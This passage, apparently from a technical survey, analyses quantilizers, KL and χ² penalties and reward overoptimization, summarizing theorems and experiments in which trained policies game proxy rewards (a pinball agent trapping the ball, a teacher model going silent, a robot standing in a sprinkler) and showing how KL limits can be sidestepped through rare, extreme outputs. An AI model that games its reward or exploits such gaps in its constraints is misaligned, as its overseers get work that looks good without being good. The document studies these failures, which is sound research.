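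How bad this is depends on the kind of harm. If the decisions don't affect one another and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each, then each term is at most 1/q times its reference value. The total is too, so the guarantee still holds. The dangerous cases are those where the harm comes from the combination of decisions. For example, a trading system that chooses every minute between buying and selling one share makes each choice at most twice as likely as a coin flip would. But over a million minutes, its trades can encode any million-bit message, including a working computer program.

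One remedy for sequential decisions is to cap how often the system visits each state of its environment. Assume that an unknown penalty attaches to some states, that it adds up over time, and that its average under the reference policy is at most η. Let Z(s) be the share of time a policy spends in state s, with later times counting for less. The worst possible penalty puts everything on the state whose share has grown the most, so the policy with the best guarantee maximizes

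E_π[reward] − η · max over s of Z_π(s) / Z_ref(s).

A computer can solve this problem in time polynomial in the number of states, so it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The solution doesn't require the decisions to be independent, but it does require the harm to be defined for each state. In the trading system, the harm depends on the whole history of trades. One could treat each history as a separate state, but then the number of states would double every minute.

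Gillen suggests keeping a single cap for the whole plan and generating the plan in pieces. The planner samples the first action from the capped distribution over complete plans, then the second action from the same distribution given the first, and so on. The finished plan is at most 1/q times as likely as before, however many steps it has. The conditional probabilities for each action are hard to compute because they depend on how good all the possible continuations are. Gillen offers no fast way to do this for a language model and asks readers for ideas.

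### Choosing q from data

The original guarantee doesn't specify how much harm is too much, so it doesn't determine what q should be. Gillen proposes deriving q from a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on data like its training data. The system learns a probability distribution over how valuable each plan might be, and tests on ordinary plans give an upper bound on this model's average error. If the error measure is shifted so that it is never negative, a policy that makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is among ordinary plans can raise the bound by at most a factor of 1/q. The system considers every account of people's values that is consistent with this looser bound and picks the policy that does best in the worst case. As the model improves and the bound tightens, the policy selects more strongly among plans.

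The best policy is always a quantilizer if the bound is on the average distance between the proxy and the true reward. The best policy under Gillen's own measure of error sometimes also cut off the very top of the ranking in toy examples, because the value estimates there were too uncertain to trust.

The guaranteed true reward depends heavily on how tight the bound is. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of an image classifier whose actual error was around 1.8%. If the bound in the normal example above were also nine times too large, with k = 0.18 instead of 0.02, the best q would rise from about 0.05 to 0.29, and the guaranteed true reward would fall from 1.66 to 0.56. Developers would then have a strong incentive to select harder than the guarantee permits, and Gillen concedes that the limit on capabilities "will be tempting to bypass."

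### What happens as q shrinks

A quantilizer keeps every output above some score t, and lowering q means raising t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens to the true reward as t goes to infinity. As before, the proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an independent error.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It requires that V has a finite mean and that X is *subexponential*, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them is responsible for nearly all of it. V's extreme values must also be sufficiently rarer than X's. Then, as t grows,

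E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

The surviving outputs are on average no better than the reference policy's, even though selection has raised their proxy reward without limit.

Theorem 6 covers the favourable case, in which the expected true reward of the surviving outputs grows without limit as t grows. This happens if V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and the chance that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the chance that it exceeds t, goes to zero. Normally distributed error satisfies the condition on X.

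The difference comes from how much more likely a better output is to pass the threshold. If the threshold is 100, an output with V = 1 needs an error of at least 99 to pass, and one with V = −1 needs an error of at least 101. If the error is normal with standard deviation 1, the better output is roughly 10⁸⁷ times as likely to pass. If the error follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the better output is only about 6% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues found the same difference for best-of-n.

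Both theorems need the error to be independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate this. In their counterexample, the true reward V is a standard normal variable. The error X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, so the average true reward stops growing as the threshold rises. The paper gives its limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because outputs with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. With either limit, the example shows that light-tailed error alone does not ensure that shrinking q keeps raising the true reward.

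Theorem 5 describes a case where selection wastes effort without doing damage. Selection does damage when the errors are larger on worse outputs, as in the simulations of Gui and colleagues, and in that case the cap of 1/q is the only protection. A smaller q loosens the guarantee in both cases, so there is little case for making q very small unless there is good reason to think the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

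### Carey's theorems and experiments

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) asked when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than both imitation and maximization, the simpler strategies at its extremes. Carey splits the true reward into an explicit part U, which the system is told, and an implicit part I, which it is not. Human demonstrations supply the reference distribution. Carey assumes that their average implicit reward is at least −k, on the idea that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still do it properly when demonstrating.

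Taylor's guarantee assumed that the implicit reward is never positive. Carey extended it to implicit rewards of at most c:

E_q[U + I] ≥ E_q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term can be large. With q = 0.1 and c = 1, it subtracts 9. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations have an implicit reward of +1 and the other 10% have −9. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the harmful 10% also have the highest explicit reward, a 0.1-quantilizer imitates only those and gets −9 every time. A ceiling on the implicit reward limits how much harm the good demonstrations can offset. Without a ceiling, the average doesn't limit how bad the worst 10% can be.

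Carey proved that when the implicit reward has a floor but no ceiling, no strategy has a stronger guarantee than the better of imitation and maximization. The floor already limits what a maximizer can lose. With neither a floor nor a ceiling, any departure from exact imitation can go arbitrarily badly. Quantilizing is therefore the best choice for tasks where the proxy may miss serious failures but is unlikely to miss great successes. This condition is plausible for summarizing a Reddit post, but much less plausible for running a company.

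In each of three simulated tasks, Carey compared a system trained to maximize the proxy, one trained to imitate all the demonstrations, and quantilizers trained to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | Size of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 9 |
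| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the ankle leans forward | Distance covered and time upright | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 4 |

All three maximizers gamed the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in every task.

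Against plain imitation the results were much weaker. Only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, did a quantilizer clearly win. Larger values of q brought no substantial improvement there, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was Video Pinball, the only task of the three where the theory offered a guarantee. (The description of the methods gives 0.125 as the smallest q, so it is not entirely clear which settings Carey ran.)

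The number of demonstrations may explain part of this. Keeping 1% of them leaves 38 examples in Hopper but only 4 in Video Pinball, which is very few for a neural network that has to learn the game from images. The trained systems were also only approximate quantilizers. In Hopper, for example, the network averaged its predicted movements for each joint instead of drawing one at random, so the cap of 1/q did not strictly apply. The experiments are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour works better than maximizing a bad proxy, but they provide little evidence that quantilizing improves on copying people.

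### Relatives of the quantilizer in current systems

In 2024, *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the discussion of quantilizers, still called the idea "more of a theoretical tool" than a design one could build. But a simple, direct test on a language model would be to draw 100 answers, pick one at random from the ten with the highest proxy reward, and see whether people prefer it to the top-scoring answer. Work from 2025 and 2026 has instead examined closely related methods.

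One method accepts any answer whose score passes a fixed threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues that beyond some score, further increases stop mattering to people. The researchers drew 20 answers from Zephyr-7B-β, an open model, for each safety-related prompt. About 90% of the answers that scored above −12 on a harmlessness reward model were harmless. However, a reward model trained to detect harmlessness is itself a proxy, and a fixed threshold does not cap density ratios. If only one answer in a million passes for some difficult prompt, requiring a pass makes that answer a million times as likely. A quantilizer avoids this because its threshold varies with the prompt.

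*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses *soft best-of-n*, which draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring higher scores. A parameter sets how strongly it favours them, from a uniform choice to ordinary best-of-n. The cap of n still holds, because the rule can return an answer only if it is among the n draws. Unlike a quantilizer, soft best-of-n always makes the top-scoring answer the most likely pick, even when the proxy overrates that answer.

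In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on a simulated robot arm. At each step, a policy proposed 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety. The team deliberately added errors to the simulator and ran 60 tasks ten times each. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of runs safely.

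| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Soft selection also reduced safety violations in all three cases. But the best degree of softness varied by kind of error, and the table shows only the best setting for each, which makes the method look better than it is. With 600 runs per setting, a gain of four points is only about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having 75 proposals. Khattar and colleagues call the method a modest mitigation.

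A stricter rule discarded every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining one with the best progress score. With noise in the object positions, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had 5 proposals and in 161 when it had 75. In every case, the simulator had wrongly predicted that the movement was safe. The filter removed the dangers the simulator could predict, but selecting from more proposals led the rule to choose more of the unsafe movements that the simulator missed.

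## What does staying close to a reference policy guarantee?

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single output can become. The KL penalty, long the standard safeguard in RLHF, instead limits an average over outputs. That average can stay small while a few outputs become thousands of times as likely, so the guarantee depends on how bad those outputs can be.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

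With a KL penalty, training maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward and β is the strength of the penalty (not the β in the curves of Gao and colleagues). To find the best policy, write the divergence as an average of logarithms and collect everything under one average:

J(π) = β · E_π[ log( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ) ].

The numerator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), turns it into one:

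π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this back gives J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*), as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows. The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The policy that maximizes J is therefore π*, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The penalty makes the best policy keep some of the reference policy's variety, whereas without it the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if others scored nearly as well. But errors in the proxy also count as evidence, and the update has no way to discount them. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*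 (2026) therefore calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood".

If one summary's proxy score is a point higher than another's, the penalty multiplies its odds against the other by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. β changes the size of this shift, but the shift always favours the summary with the higher proxy score.

Proxy A from the previous section's five-output model, which overrates the two rare outputs, shows what this means for the true reward.

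| β | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.17 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Approaching 0 | 5.3 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The proxy and the reference policy determine a single path of policies, and changing β only moves the policy along it. A good β gives a policy close to the best one on that path, but no β can reach a better policy off it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* notes that a hard cap on divergence gives the same family of policies, with β set to whatever value meets the cap.

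Differentiating the formula for π* shows that, as 1/β grows, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward among the current policy's outputs. Average true reward therefore rises while the two are positively correlated among those outputs and falls once the correlation turns negative. A positive correlation among the reference policy's outputs guarantees only that average true reward rises at first.

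In the normal model of the summarizer, the covariance never changes sign. With β = 1, true reward rises by 1, the length error by 0.5 and the tone error by 0.5, and the policy diverges from the reference by one nat. Halving β doubles all three increases and quadruples the divergence. True reward makes up half of the proxy gain at either setting.

### What three kinds of limit bound

Developers could limit the density ratio in three ways. They could cap its largest value, as a quantilizer does. They could cap its average over the new policy's outputs, which limits the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared), defined as that average minus 1. Or they could cap the average of its logarithm, which limits the KL divergence.

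As with a quantilizer, a cap on the density ratio limits any nonnegative cost without further assumptions.

A χ² limit works through the variance. For any error X, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[X] − E_ref[X] ≤ √( Var_ref(X) · χ²(π‖π_ref) ).

This suits learned reward models, because ordinary training aims for a small squared error on outputs like those of the reference policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to training on a fixed set of human comparisons, and argues that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting gaps in such data. With a χ² penalty, the number of comparisons needed to match a given good policy depends on the average density ratio of that policy alone. Methods without this protection may need data that cover every policy the training could consider.

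The KL bound follows from the derivation above. Since J(π) is never more than β log Z, putting X in place of r and 1/t in place of β gives, for a divergence of K nats and any t > 0,

E_π[X] ≤ ( K + log E_ref[exp(tX)] ) / t.

The right-hand side is finite only if the average of exp(tX) is finite for some t, which requires extreme errors to be exponentially rare. If X is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that log E_ref[exp(t(X − E_ref[X]))] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, the rise is at most σ√(2K), the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived for normally distributed rewards. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* stresses that the bound comes from the tails under the reference policy, so no training algorithm can exceed it.

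This bound holds even if the error depends on the true reward. In the summarizer, whose total error has a standard deviation of 1, a move of one nat can raise the error by at most 1.41. The proxy gain was 2, so at least 0.59 of it must be real. (The actual figure was 1.)

Best-of-1,000 shows how the three bounds compare on one policy.

| Limit | Value for best-of-1,000 | What must be known under the reference policy | Resulting bound |
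|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 1,000 | The average of a nonnegative cost | 1,000 times that average |
| χ² divergence | 499 | The variance of the error | A rise of 22.3 standard deviations |
| KL divergence | 5.9 nats | That the error is sub-Gaussian, and its σ | A rise of 3.4σ |

The KL bound is by far the tightest, and it is close to the actual gain from taking the best of 1,000 normal draws, which is 3.2 standard deviations. But it also requires the strongest assumption.

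The difference between χ² and KL matters most for rare disasters. If the reference policy does something with a tiny probability ε, raising that probability to p adds roughly p²/ε to the χ² divergence, but only about p · log(p/ε) to the KL divergence. The reference policy writes the false accusation once in 100,000 summaries. A policy that writes it in a tenth of all summaries has a KL divergence of only 0.83 nats, less than half that of best-of-16. Yet this policy makes the accusation 10,000 times as likely, while best-of-16 makes it at most 16 times as likely. The policy's χ² divergence is about 1,000, twice that of best-of-1,000.

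Under a χ² penalty, the optimal policy still favors responses with higher proxy rewards. Above a cut-off, its density ratio to the reference policy grows linearly with the proxy reward, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. Extreme scores therefore have less influence, but the policy can still gain reward by exploiting a common bias, such as higher scores for longer responses.

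### When extreme errors are too common

Kwa and colleagues worked out what happens when the KL bound's assumption fails. They call an error X *heavy-tailed* if, for every t > 0, the probability that X exceeds x, multiplied by exp(tx), goes to infinity as x grows. The average of exp(tX) is then infinite, so the bound above gives no finite limit.

Their Theorem 1 shows that a small KL divergence from a heavy-tailed distribution does not limit the mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is a constant large enough to bring the mean above M. Values above t then occur c/t of the time, so they add at least about c to the mean. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)), where P(X > t) is the original probability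 of exceeding t. In a heavy-tailed distribution that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises.

A Pareto distribution with P(X > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1 makes the numbers easy. Values above 10,000 have a probability of 10⁻⁸ and average 20,000. Raising their probability to 0.001 adds 0.001 · 20,000 = 20 to the mean, and the divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats.

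With a unit normal distribution, the mean can rise by only about 0.15 for the same divergence. In the Pareto case, a given increase in the mean also requires less divergence when the added probability is on more extreme values. For example, putting a probability of one in a million on values above 100 million raises the mean by about 200 with a divergence of 0.00002 nats.

In the light-tailed case (Theorem 2), a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, which returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. This follows from the inequality in the previous subsection.

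Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. Writing a token appends it to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore reweight whole texts according to whether their reward exceeds t, then compute the token probabilities that produce the new distribution. The resulting policy has an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, Theorem 2 applies to it, so the policy's average true reward stays near the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the true reward only fails to improve. The policy would do actual damage if the harm were heavy-tailed, because Theorem 1 would then apply to the harm.

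So when errors are heavy-tailed, a KL limit can relocate the pressure. Padding every summary adds divergence on every summary, but producing one absurd, vastly overrated summary in a thousand adds very little. Kwa and colleagues give a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it games the reward and how severely. If its divergence cannot grow, the policy does best by gaming more severely and lowering the quality of its answers to stay within the limit.

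Theorem 1 proves that these harmful policies exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Other policies may earn as much penalized reward and also have a high true reward, and which kind emerges depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow, in which case true reward could grow too.

Theorem 4 is the favourable result. If the true reward V and the error X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the average true reward of π* grows without limit as β goes to zero. Independence does most of the work here. Since exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), the reweighting shifts V exactly as it would if the proxy had no error at all. (The argument also needs tails lighter than any exponential. Otherwise Z becomes infinite once β is small enough, and π* doesn't exist.)

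The theorem cannot apply to the reward models of Gao and colleagues, because their gold reward fell. The errors in those models either had heavy tails or depended on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat.

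The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts matter most, because a chat model is a far more realistic reference policy than a random token generator.

Sampling reveals little about very rare outputs, so the team also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed to find inputs that break language models. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Llama's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, far less than ordinary selection gains for the same divergence.

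This is fair evidence against easy-to-reach extreme scores, at least in these two models, but weaker evidence about tails in general. The dangerous values in the Pareto example have a probability of 10⁻⁸, so a sample of 16,000 would almost certainly miss them. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed, since two heavy tails could in principle cancel.

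A bounded reward removes the problem in Theorem 1, but clipping a reward can create a new error if large values matter. For example, if a trading system is rewarded for profit and that reward is clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

The guarantees so far compare a policy with its reference policy, so they are only as good as the reference policy. Developers would like the policy to stay close to how trustworthy people would act, but the reference policy is a model that predicts what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can make a KL limit nearly useless.

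The first problem is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take a certain action, and an imitator gives it a probability of one in a million. The imitator is an excellent model of people, and a policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it. Yet the policy's divergence from people is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do. Imitation training keeps KL(people‖imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(policy‖people) being small.

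The second problem arises in novel situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program expressing it. For any event that has never happened, each hypothesis has a variant that agrees with it until the event occurs and then predicts that people will pursue the highest possible reward. Data collected before the event cannot distinguish the two. If the variant's program is only Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.

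Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to reward-maximizing behaviour, even if no person would ever behave like that. A policy that switches to this behaviour has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits. With Δ = 20, the total is at most about 14 nats, however many actions the policy then takes. Their Theorem 1 makes this precise. Δ is small if the event, the reward function and one further number, which combines the target reward with the imitator's own predictions, all have short descriptions.

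More data helps very little. As experience accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the team also ran an experiment. The policy and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without any RLHF, continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. The policy wrote the teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote the student's and also served as the reference policy. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The team set a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole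 conversation instead of a penalty, because it couldn't find a fixed penalty that worked. The policy either ignored the penalty after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because the classifier rated it as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, to fit in more empty replies. It used most of its budget at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward silence but could not become completely silent. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat version in 89%.

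With a total divergence budget of 10 nats, silent turns were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats they were more frequent in the longer ones. This happened even though the same budget gives a longer conversation a lower divergence per token. Developers who watch only the average divergence per token could miss such a change.

A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, so they conclude that the policy was further from people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, because the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it earns a high reward. Silence earns a high reward, but that isn't why it is simple. The results come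 from three runs at 20 nats and three at 10, after the team discarded a fourth that had learned too little.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set, no action gets a higher probability than people would give it, so a policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the people. Whenever the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. In theory, these requests become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

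### Limiting states instead of actions

Small changes in behaviour can also add up outside text generation. In one example from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a policy controls a simulated diabetic patient's insulin over many steps. The proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

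They call a proxy ρ-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is ρ > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Their remedy, which resembles the cap on state visits for sequential quantilizers, limits a policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definitions.

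Measure each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy. Theorem 5.1 in *Correlated Proxies* then says that any policy that stays within the states and actions the reference policy visits satisfies

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ],

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. To prove it, subtract ρ times the true reward from the proxy reward. What remains has a variance of 1 − ρ², and the χ² inequality from earlier limits how far its average can move.

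With ρ = 0.8, the guarantee becomes useful once the proxy gain exceeds 0.6 times the square root of χ². Developers who know ρ can check this without seeing the true reward. A low average squared error on the reference policy's behaviour implies a high ρ. But the bound can be too conservative: for every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive guarantee.

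They also prove that penalizing changes in actions cannot give a comparable guarantee, for any standard divergence and any scaling of it. One part of their counterexample has a good state that the reference policy leaves with a small probability at each step. The new policy doubles that probability and, after leaving, stays in a bad state that has a higher proxy reward. If the reference policy leaves 1% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the average KL divergence between the two policies' actions is about 0.001 nats per step in this part of the environment. But the share of time spent in the good state falls from a half to a third, and the KL divergence between the two policies' shares of time in each state is about 0.06 nats.

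The experiments compared several penalties in five environments, with five random seeds each. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
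| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | – | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In glucose control, nearly all the further improvement came from penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of in actions, and the choice between KL and χ² hardly mattered. For the tomato-watering robot, whose proxy rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler where every plant looked watered, most of the improvement came from using χ² instead of KL. Kwa and colleagues had noted that KL divergence's weakness with heavy tails remains when it is applied to states.

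Staying close to the reference policy also limited performance. A pandemic policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65, far better than any penalized policy. The comparison also used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength. Developers cannot do this in practice, although the occupancy and χ² penalties did work over a wider range of strengths.

Occupancy is harder to penalize than actions because nobody can calculate it exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate the density ratio. The policy then optimizes against that estimate, so it could also learn to exploit the network's errors. They retrained the network throughout, which should reduce this risk.

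For a language model that writes a single response, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting occupancy, so only the choice of divergence matters. A χ² penalty gave a median of 16.94 and KL gave 16.81, a difference smaller than the 0.27 spread across seeds in the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expected limits on actions and occupancy to have different effects for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the agent's whole history, the two KL divergences still match, because the probabilities of the tools' responses cancel in the density ratio. They differ if many histories can produce the same state, as with the files on a computer, where much of the harm would also be.

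## What do KL penalties change in measured training runs?

The formula for π* describes the policy that training with a KL penalty would reach if it fully optimized its objective. Real runs stop earlier, and the formula doesn't describe the path they take, so researchers have to measure the penalty's effect. In 2022, Gao and colleagues repeated their PPO runs with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward at any given divergence from the starting policy was the same whatever the penalty, so the gold-KL frontier did not move. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping training early.

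At the same divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one. Suppose that at 10 nats both kinds of run have a gold reward of 0.6, but the proxy reward is 1.0 without a penalty and 1.2 with one. The proxy then overstates quality by 0.4 without the penalty and by 0.6 with it, so all of the extra proxy reward is error.

This is probably because the penalty discourages changes to the policy that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, so more of the policy's divergence comes from changes that raise the proxy reward. In the normal model of the summarizer, half of the extra proxy reward would have reflected a gain in true reward, but in these runs no measurable part of it did. A developer who compared two runs at equal divergence and kept the one with the higher proxy reward would have wrongly credited the penalty with an improvement.

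Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Their runs without a penalty were still constrained, because PPO limits the size of each update. That limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the team did not know why.

### Training directly on preferences

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy on human comparisons. The best known, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), takes the formula for π* and solves it for the reward:

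r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Two summaries of the same post share the same Z, so the last term cancels in a comparison. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ] − β log[ π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ] ),

where y_w is the summary that labelers preferred and y_l the other one. On paper, the KL penalty is still there, with strength β.

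Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data at seven values of the penalty coefficient β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. Under loose penalties, the models did best after seeing a quarter of the data. The main exception was the largest IPO model, whose win rate declined little or not at all.

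The win rates fit the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues, where d is again the square root of the divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fit about equally well, so the fits give no reason to prefer either shape.

A policy can minimize DPO's loss and still move far from the reference policy, even though the loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. Suppose that labelers compared two summaries twice and chose a different one each time, and that a third summary never appears in the data. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them reaches this minimum, but so does one that writes the third summary almost every time. Ordinary RLHF would penalize the policy for that third summary because it measures divergence on the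 policy's own outputs, while DPO's loss covers only outputs in the dataset. Results from DPO are therefore weak evidence about KL penalties in reinforcement learning, but they do show that a KL term in the derivation does not guarantee a limit on divergence in practice.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained 2.8-billion-parameter models with a correction that discourages DPO from favouring longer summaries. The correction changed the frontier of win rate against divergence and raised length-adjusted win rates. But over part of the range the corrected models did worse than the uncorrected ones, and they still overoptimized, perhaps even more. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that length is not the only feature a policy can exploit. This may be a case of relocation, since optimization continued to do harm after the correction had made length, the most obvious target, harder to exploit. Confirming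 this would require finding another feature that became exaggerated, and the experiment did not identify one. GPT-4's own preferences could also account for some of the difference.

The team also checked how well a summary's length predicted the logarithm of its density ratio in each model. Length explained more of the variation in small models than in large ones, and more under a tight KL budget than under a loose one. The proposed explanation is that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data. In the normal model, changing β doesn't change the mix of quality, length and tone in the proxy gain. But if this explanation is right, a strong penalty reduces total selection while giving length a larger share of it.

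### Moving the reference and preferring flat regions

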